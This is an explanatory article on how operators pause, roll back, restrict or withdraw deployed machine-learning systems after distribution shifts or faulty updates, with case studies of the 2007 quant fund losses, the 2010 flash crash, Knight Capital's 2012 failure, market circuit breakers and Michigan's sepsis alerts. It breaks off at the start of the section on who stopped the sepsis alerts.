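# How deployed AI systems get paused or rolled back after sudden changes in the world

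## What pausing and rolling back a deployed model involve

A machine-learning model is a program that its makers fit to past cases. For example, a bank might fit a model to old loan applications and records of who repaid, then use it to score new applicants. The bank is the model's operator, the organisation that runs the deployed system and can switch it off. Pausing a model means stopping all or part of its use with the intention of restarting it. Rolling it back means replacing the running version with an earlier one. Software engineers routinely do both, mostly because of bugs in released software.

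Deciding whether to pause or roll back a model is harder when nobody has changed the system. A pandemic, a market panic or a sudden rise in mask-wearing can make old cases a bad guide to new ones, sometimes within hours, even though the program still runs exactly as its makers built it. A world shift is an abrupt change of this kind, outside the system, that makes the model's inputs, or what those inputs predict, differ from the training data. A faulty update, by contrast, is a change the operator made to the system.

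### Three ways a world shift can break a model

Write x for what goes into a model (an X-ray, a loan application) and y for the outcome it should predict (a disease, a default). P(x) is then how often each kind of input turns up, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input, which is the quantity most models estimate. The terms hang together, because the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

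P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the model's training didn't determine how it would treat drawings.

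The share of outcomes can change too. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. This can happen during an outbreak of an illness. Suppose that 80% of people with the illness cough, as do 10% of people without it. A patient who coughs has about a 7% chance of being ill when 1% of patients are ill, and about a 47% chance when 10% are. A model fitted when the rate was 1% will keep giving the lower figure. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, uses a pandemic as its example of label shift.

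Label shift has a simple correction that needs no new diagnoses. Let C be the table of how often the model predicts outcome i when the truth is j, measured on old data, and let μ be the average of its predictions on the new cases. Solving C·p = μ gives p, the share of each outcome among the new cases, and the operator can then reweight the old data to match. Dive into Deep Learning lists three conditions for this method: the model was reasonably accurate to begin with, no new kind of outcome (such as a new disease) has appeared, and the shift is in fact label shift.

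In concept shift, the relation between inputs x and labels y changes, so P(y|x) moves even if the inputs look the same as before. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a translation model that picks the right word in one region picks the wrong one in another. The relation can also change over time. After 2020, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might instead be COVID-19. Concept shift is the hardest shift to repair, and severe cases may require collecting new labels and retraining the model from scratch.

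A single event can involve more than one type of change. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains this by changes in both the mix of patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

### Why a rollback repairs a faulty update and may not help after a world shift

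Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" when a new release causes problems. The rule makes sense because releases are among the most common causes of outages, according to Hilton (2017), a Google engineer, who wrote that the company's reliability teams assume every release may contain bugs. It also makes sense because the earlier version was working just before the release, and the world has not changed since. OpenAI used this kind of remedy in 2025 when it rolled back a GPT-4o update.

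The argument for rolling back to an earlier version fails after a sudden change in the world, because that version learned from data at least as old as the current version's and worked under conditions that no longer hold. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out that a new model can also pass a comparison with the old one when the change has degraded both. They therefore add an absolute floor, which requires a model to at least beat the policy of always guessing the most common outcome.

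After the world changes, rollback still has one use, which is to undo a hasty repair. An operator who retrains on the first strange data may end up with a worse model than the old one, particularly if the data came from a failed sensor or feed. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a policy that could retrain, raise an alert or roll back with six alternatives on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five partly synthetic. When a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and rollback with it, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining carried a higher penalty, the three-way policy beat periodic retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Rollback lost to plain retraining even on a stream with corrupted inputs that was designed to show it at its best. The experimental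 case for rollback as an answer to drift is therefore thin, although the experiments treated all errors as equally serious, which a hospital would not.

Some faults fit neither category well. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the *Supplement* to their letter, describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched records software. The patients and the model were the same, but the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. An earlier version of the model would have received the same altered inputs, so the repair was to change how the data was entered into the model.

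### The responses, from override to withdrawal

| Response | What the operator does | What does the work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Leaves the model running while people or fixed rules correct its output | The model and the corrections |
| Retrain | Fits the model again, on data from after the shift | The old model, until the new one is ready |
| Restrict | Cuts off some users, uses or functions | The model, for whatever remains |
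| Pause | Stops the model, or part of its use, meaning to restart it | A fallback: people, simple rules, an older version or nothing |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version in place of the current one | The earlier version |
| Withdraw | Takes the model out of service with no plan to bring it back | Another product, people or nothing |

The order roughly follows how much of the current model the operator gives up. The order of harm to users can differ, because they may not notice a rollback, while a pause with no fallback leaves them without service.

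Overrides are popular because they are quick. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers who run machine-learning systems for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. One engineer's model kept misidentifying the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. Relabelling the training data was too much work, so the engineer added a simple text-matching rule. Another engineer, who ran a customer-support chatbot, blocked any reply that contained a time of day because the model might invent opening hours. Such rules accumulate, and one engineer said that even after a model had improved, removing its filters was too risky because nobody could foresee what else would fail.

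Retraining a model after a sudden change in the world takes time because the new model needs outcomes from after the change. In the default set-up of Sadeghian and colleagues, retraining uses a window of 2,700 cases, 70% of which must have known outcomes, and each outcome arrives 800 cases late. The earliest possible retraining therefore comes about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases after the change begins. Testing the new model, first on a fifth of the traffic and then on all of it, takes another 3,700 cases. The operator therefore has to rely on the old model or find another response for about 6,400 cases.

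*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), gives the fullest list of restrictions. An operator can block particular users or keep only approved ones, cap requests per hour, filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, or forbid high-stakes uses. These restrictions depend on users reaching the model through the company's own interface, and are largely unenforceable once anyone can download it. The most severe measures on the list include removing the model from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and banning redeployment until an independent review approves it. The company can also remove earlier versions from the market if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

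A model is easiest to withdraw soon after its release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either by then, and worry that companies will hesitate more once many other services depend on a model. Having a replacement ready makes withdrawal less disruptive. Several of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model as a fallback, and one was prepared to switch to a less profitable model.

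### Five moments between the shift and the restart

The history of a stop has five dates: the onset, the first signal, the decision to stop, the halt, and the restart. The onset is when the change in the world or the faulty behaviour begins. The first signal is the earliest observation that something is wrong, even if nobody acts on it. The time to stop is the time from the onset to the halt. The trigger is the observation or rule that led to the decision, and it may come well after the first signal.

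The onset of a change is hard to determine, since people usually date it in hindsight. Automatic detectors have the same difficulty because they must gather evidence before raising an alarm. The alarm therefore comes after the change, and the software has to estimate when the change began.

Much of the work between the first sign of trouble and the halt is finding out which team is responsible. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, followed incidents at Microsoft through detection, triage (choosing the team responsible), diagnosis and mitigation. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Incidents that people reported went to the wrong team more often and took longer to resolve. Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times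 as long to mitigate on average as the others (1.12 units of time against 0.65). Rollback resolved 15.2% of the serious generative AI incidents, and engineers used it when a change to code or settings had caused the problem.

Operators can halt a model sooner after a warning sign if they decide in advance what will trigger a halt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that spread fast and manual ones for cases that need thought or that monitoring has missed. Operators can also set a rule for when retraining may resume. In a scheme by Sadeghian and colleagues, a rollback caused by corrupted data blocks retraining until 200 consecutive clean cases have arrived or a time limit runs out.

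### Label delay, and what operators watch instead of accuracy

Comparing a model's predictions with what actually happened can show that it is failing, but only after a label delay, the wait between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a blind period and gives typical lengths: days to weeks for card fraud, because customers have to spot the charge; months to years for insurance claims; and sometimes years for clinical outcomes. Some outcomes are never observed, as when a lender turns down an applicant and does not learn whether that person would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these missing outcomes as a separate labelling pattern.

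*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels affect an alarm set to go off when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay it went off several steps late, and with a one-month delay it never went off. The last result was almost inevitable because the month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but in a fast crisis the delay can similarly take up most of the time an operator has to respond.

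An operator can check inputs and outputs immediately to see whether incoming cases still resemble the training data and whether the model has begun to give a particular answer far more often than it used to. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. During the first wave of COVID-19, the model's average accuracy score barely changed, but a statistical test on images and outputs together detected the shift after some delay. The shift may have done this model little harm, or the average may have hidden harm to particular diagnoses. In simulated shifts, scores for single diagnoses changed more than the averages did.

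These checks also take time because they need many images. With samples of 500 images, the test used by Kore and colleagues never detected a simulated rise in the share of male patients. With samples of 4,000, it detected the rise once it reached 40%. A small clinic could need months to take that many X-rays. The results also depend on the period being compared. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one block, but a clear one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. Retraining their model whenever a shift was detected improved its predictions of death in hospital during the pandemic.

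A pure concept shift changes the correct labels without changing the inputs, so no check on inputs can detect it. In Solozobov's test on about 590,000 card transactions, label-free monitoring caught every simulated shift that altered the inputs but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence does not solve the problem, because a concept shift also makes the confidence scores unreliable, and the estimates then tend to be too high.

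Complaints matter because a doctor who sees a sepsis alert on a patient who plainly has something else has, in effect, an early label. Finlayson and colleagues therefore ask hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report when a model conflicts with their own judgment, alongside technical monitoring. More automatic alarms are no substitute for these reports, because people may ignore them. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and the study found that frequent false alarms led people to silence alerts.

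### Where the timings come from

Four kinds of record supply dates for these moments, with varying reliability. Regulators' investigations are the most reliable, because investigators can demand logs and testimony and have no product to defend. Measurement studies date the change in the data precisely but often don't record a decision. Kore and colleagues and Subasri and colleagues, for example, worked on stored records, so they had no live model to switch off. Operators' own accounts are often the only source for who decided and why, but operators choose what to include. Press reports usually date the halt, which the public can see, but are weak on the onset and the first signal.

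All four leave out unpublished failures, and there are probably a great many of these. Chen and colleagues drew on hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI in one company's internal database, from June 2020 to February 2024. Company policy kept the actual numbers out of the paper, so it gives repair times in unnamed units rather than hours. Such a database will also lack models that went wrong without anyone noticing. The published cases therefore probably lean towards large, visible failures that somebody stopped, and the times to stop calculated from them may well be shorter than is typical.

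## Trading algorithms and market halts since 2007

Financial markets have the longest record of automated systems that people had to stop quickly. Exchanges log every order, so investigators can often date a stop to the minute or even the second. Label delay is also short, because prices soon show whether a bet has paid off. Stopping a system is hard in finance because doing so can move prices. A firm that abandons a trading strategy usually has to sell what the strategy bought, which can hurt the firm and everyone else who holds the same shares.

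### August 2007: funds that stopped before the rebound

Many hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, use models to choose shares. A common type buys shares that its model ranks highly and sells short an equal value of shares that rank badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A rise in the whole market then brings gains on the shares the fund owns and losses on those it has sold short, so traders call these funds market-neutral. Many also borrow heavily to make larger bets.

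By the middle of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable funds that relied on quantitative trading models had lost between 5% and 30% since the start of the month. The heavy losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the rest of the market looked calm. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the usual risk models had been right, moves that large would practically never happen.

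The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week with a simulated fund. Every day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The weight of share i in the portfolio was

w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where R_i is the share's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all the shares, and N is their number. The strategy earns money when prices swing back after a move, as they usually had since 1995. Khandani and Lo gave the fund $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every dollar of its own capital. The last column of the table compounds their daily returns.

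| Day in August 2007 | Return on the fund's capital | What remained of $100 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that closed every position on Tuesday evening would have kept about $95, slightly more than one that waited until Friday evening. Closing on Wednesday evening would have left $85, and on Thursday evening $75. Stopping therefore beat waiting only on the first day, and the figures overstate even that advantage because they leave out the cost of selling so many shares at once.

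Khandani and Lo infer that most of the affected funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening because of the size of their own losses. Some chose to, and others had broken limits set by the banks that lent to them. Khandani and Lo call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds sold at once that they caused Thursday's losses. The same funds then had less money invested when prices swung back on Friday.

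The losses probably began outside these funds' own market. Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank desk, perhaps with losses on mortgage investments, sold a share portfolio quickly to reduce its risk. This lowered the prices of shares the seller had owned and raised the prices of those it had sold short. Other funds held many of the same positions, because they had fitted similar models to the same price history and often used the same commercial risk software. They lost money and sold in turn, causing further losses at other funds.

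For three days, the relation that such models depended on reversed, and shares that had fallen kept falling. This was a concept shift, so a rollback would not have helped. Unlike most concept shifts, the models' own users caused this one, and it ended when they finished selling. Kane and Enos (2008) give a similar explanation in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* and call the danger "crowd risk". They found that portfolios that traded on different time scales, and usually moved independently, became more than 80% correlated.

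Managers could have had an earlier warning. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to date a first burst of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one to Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. If most funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening, they took about three days to stop, counting from Monday's selling, or about eight days from the first burst. But Khandani and Lo found these bursts only through a simulation run long afterwards.

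The rebound does not prove that the funds should have done nothing. On Wednesday evening a manager could not know whether prices would recover, and a fund with eightfold leverage can go bankrupt while it waits. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed after a similar spiral of losses and forced sales. Khandani and Lo also think that the 2007 rebound came quickly because the funds held shares, which trade on public exchanges. They expect that the losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower if the funds had held contracts that rarely trade. They call all of these conclusions tentative because they relied on one simple simulated strategy, had no access to any fund's records, and could not tell whether the first seller acted by choice.

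### The flash crash of 2010 and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010 software automatically paused a market. The joint report of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces that day's crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a fall. The company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

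Trading volume is normally a fair guide to how much a market can absorb. In a panic, however, volume rises because people are rushing to sell, and a program set to sell 9% of volume then sells faster. If volume rose from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 9,000 a minute. The program still works as designed, but volume, its only input, no longer shows how much the market can absorb.

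The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and then rebounded within minutes, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges and their advisers. At roughly 2:45, about when the index turned, a safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the rally, because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

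CME's explanation of how its five-second pause helped is plausible, although CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without it. A fast seller uses up the waiting buy orders, and the price then drops to whatever the next buyer is offering. During a pause, new buy orders can collect while no sales use them up. Five seconds is very little time for a person, but much of the buying is done by programs that can respond within it.

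The stock market had no equivalent. A general halt required the Dow to fall at least 10%, which it never did, and a 10% fall no longer triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 p.m. prices, and some traded at a penny. Such trades were possible because dealers who had to quote prices at all times could post "stub quotes", placeholder offers so far from the market price that nobody expected them to be filled. The SEC banned stub quotes after the crash.

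### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

In 2012, a faulty update at the broker Knight Capital caused damage in an otherwise ordinary market. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's automatic order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have sent orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

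In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange planned to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and they reused that function's switch, a flag that could be set to "yes" on an order. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

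Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers from 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

The first signal came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and an internal system at Knight responded with e-mails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

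When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost over $460 million on them. Its trading also affected the market for others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

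Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, so they now started Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one.

Following Google's rule of rolling back first would have been a mistake for Knight, because its old code was harmless only while no order carried the flag. A rollback changes the program but leaves everything else, including incoming orders, stored data and settings in other systems, as the update made it, so an earlier version can run under conditions it never met before. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because Knight could have done it without a theory about the cause. The SEC's order does not include the time of the rollback or how Knight finally stopped the router.

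### What the SEC found missing

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. They grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately.

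Staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that showed positions after the trades took place. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and showed wrong figures. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the new ones.

The SEC faulted Knight for having no firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically block further orders. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have shown that morning that 212 orders had entered and millions had left. Its price control kept orders within 9.5% of the best current price, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212.

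Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through a serious malfunction, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to fix the system instead of disconnecting it. Disconnecting would have cut off customers and cost Knight business, and an engineer searching for a bug may not feel entitled to make that choice.

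One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

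Varma disputes the SEC's list in a 2013 finance blog post, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. He thinks Knight's biggest failure was changing the counting step in 2005 without retesting the code that used it, and that the missed server was perhaps the least serious. He also rejects the demand for controls inside the router, arguing that a routine called only by other code need not repeat earlier checks. Varma is right that a test in 2005 would have found the defect. His objection to the controls is weaker, because the fault arose in the router itself, after all the earlier checks, and only a check on the router's output could have caught it.

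### The rules that halt trading automatically

A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, while a kill switch stops one firm's system. US rules cover both, and the 2010 flash crash shaped most of those rules.

The SEC adopted the market access rule for individual firms in November 2010. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they go out if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, are wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Most of these requirements already applied to Knight on 1 August 2012. That March, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its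 first case under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The exchanges first tried pausing trading in single shares after a large price move. They then replaced this rule with price bands, under a plan they filed in April 2011, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The bands lie a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the preceding five minutes, and trades outside them are not allowed. If the price reaches a band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, gives the usual widths as 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the share and its price, with many of the bands doubling for the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Because the bands move with the average price, a share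 can still fall a long way if it falls gradually.

The market-wide circuit breaker measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All US share and share-option trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt from 3:25 p.m.; at most once a day |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | No halt from 3:25 p.m.; at most once a day |
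| 20% | Trading stops until the next trading day | None |

Trading halts automatically when the index falls 7%. A computer receives the index's value every second and sends out a message when it reaches that threshold. Each exchange then halts the shares listed on it, more than 9,000 across all exchanges, and the options markets follow. To restart trading, exchanges hold an auction in each share, where they collect buy and sell orders and look for a single price at which to match them. This avoids a rush of trading in the first second. The exchanges rehearse the procedure four times a year.

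In March 2020, CME still had to stop futures trading by hand when the stock market halted. It did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce each halt. The MWCB Working Group found that this took about a minute each time and that roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

### Whether the halts of March 2020 helped

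Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker tripped on only one day, 27 October 1997. The pandemic then triggered it four times in ten days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
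| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, but the exchanges had aimed only to slow the fall and give buyers time to gather.

The Working Group judged the halts a success by that standard. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. Second-to-second price swings shrank after the restarts. Rapid price rises triggered most of the single-share pauses that followed, except on 18 March, when rises and falls triggered about equal numbers. Trading restarted fastest on 18 March,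 perhaps partly because traders had already been through three halts.

This evidence has weaknesses. The exchanges were assessing their own system, with advice from large trading firms, and did not compare the halts with similar days on which trading continued. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most unsettled, so some of the calming would probably have happened anyway. The report also overstates its result. It concludes that price swings after the halts were at about their January 2020 level, but its analysis found this only for exchange-traded funds, while swings in ordinary shares settled at the level of that turbulent spring.

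The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, studied the same halts with detailed trading data. On average, returns stabilised after trading resumed, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. Investment Executive reported that the study also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices after the halts, which made trading more expensive for anyone who had to sell. Dealers widen this gap when they are less sure what a share is worth.

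Single-share pauses, which were meant for isolated accidents, became far more common that month. They affected more than 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### Selling before the halt

A halt that traders can see coming may also make a fall worse. If they expect trading to stop at a certain level, they have a reason to sell before the market reaches it, and their selling brings the halt closer. Traders call this the magnet effect.

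In the best-known case, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before, and set the first threshold at 5%. Falling prices triggered it on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article from MIT's business school, describes a theory by the finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors about what can go wrong in such cases.

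Chen argues that halts create a risk for shareholders, who cannot sell while trading is stopped, whatever the news. This risk is greatest when the outlook is most uncertain. Some shareholders therefore want to hold less before a halt begins, but other investors will buy their shares only at a lower price. As the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, a halt becomes more likely and the pressure to sell grows. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers prices in general and makes them more volatile near the threshold, compared with an identical market without one.

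Chen and his co-authors then looked for the pattern in E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market came closer to a threshold, prices swung more, large drops became more likely, and more contracts changed hands. Price swings also increased faster near the threshold. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is hard to rule out. The market gets close to a threshold only after falling a long way, and large falls make prices volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

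The exchanges based their replies on fewer cases. The Working Group pointed to 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned around without reaching 7%. On the other four days it fell past 7% after the restart but never reached 13%, so neither threshold appeared to pull prices towards it. The WFE found that traders tended to avoid selling aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. These findings count against a strong magnet effect at 7% in the US market. They provide little evidence about China's tighter threshold or about the 20% level, which closes the market for the day and which the US index has not reached since the rule took its current form. The Working Group drew no conclusion about 20%.

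The two sides may also be describing different conditions. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold in March 2020, and he takes this as a sign that the market was working and would probably have managed without the halts. Prices were falling then because of real news about a pandemic. On 6 May 2010 they fell because buyers had briefly disappeared, and they recovered within minutes. A pause is more useful in the second situation because it can bring buyers back, whereas it cannot change the news behind a fall like the one in 2020. A trigger based only on price does not distinguish between the two situations, so Chen advises regulators to look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading.

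### Choosing and revising the threshold

The US threshold for halting trading has gone up and down since 1988. The exchanges designed the first version after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. They set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then equivalent to 12% and 19%. As the Dow rose, the same point falls became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but even these soon represented modest moves.

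At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points in the Dow, or 4.54%, triggered a half-hour trading halt. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in only 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that buyers had run out. According to the Working Group's history, the narrow gap between the two triggers and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the restart.

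The exchanges then switched to percentages, with a first halt at 10%. This proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell 9% and recovered while share trading continued. The present levels of 7%, 13% and 20% are a compromise between the two experiences. Chen would set wider limits in markets where prices normally move more, such as China's, than in the United States. In a volatile market, prices often come close to a tight limit, so the rush to sell before a halt can start on any bad day.

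The exchanges also found that triggers in linked markets can conflict. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, E-mini futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the limit below which they could not trade. Investors therefore could not see how much further the futures would have fallen by the time the stock market opened. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. After a halt, it also began to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current price to go by.

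In March 2022, the SEC made the market-wide circuit breaker permanent after years as a pilot. Its order requires the exchanges to review how the breaker works whenever the market falls by 5%, even if trading is not halted.

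## A hospital switches off its sepsis alerts, April 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that the model was raising far too many. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives, so a hospital has reason to hesitate before silencing a warning. The trigger was the nurses' complaints, rather than a published threshold like the one US stock exchanges use to halt trading when an index falls.

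### How the model raises an alert

Epic Systems, a company that sells software for patient records, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are facts about the patient, and the b's are weights that Epic fitted to past cases. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the model has 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and earlier hospital visits. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the past cases came from three health care organisations, and that Michigan was not one of them.

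The software recalculates each patient's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who has studied the model, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. At Michigan a score of 6 or more raises an alert, a threshold the hospital's operations committee chose from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Even with perfectly accurate scores, a threshold this low would produce many false alarms, because about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours.

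The alert appears in the record software that nurses and doctors already have open, and each hospital decides who sees it and how. Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, sorts patients into four risk groups and interrupts staff only for the top two, as *Alert to Action* describes. Michigan has a separate sepsis warning for children, which goes to nurses' phones with an instruction to screen the child immediately, according to Epic's *Diagnosing Pediatric Sepsis Within Two Minutes*. Alerts like these give nurses a task, so more alerts mean more work even when the alerts are right.

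### Who stopped the alerts, and what happened next

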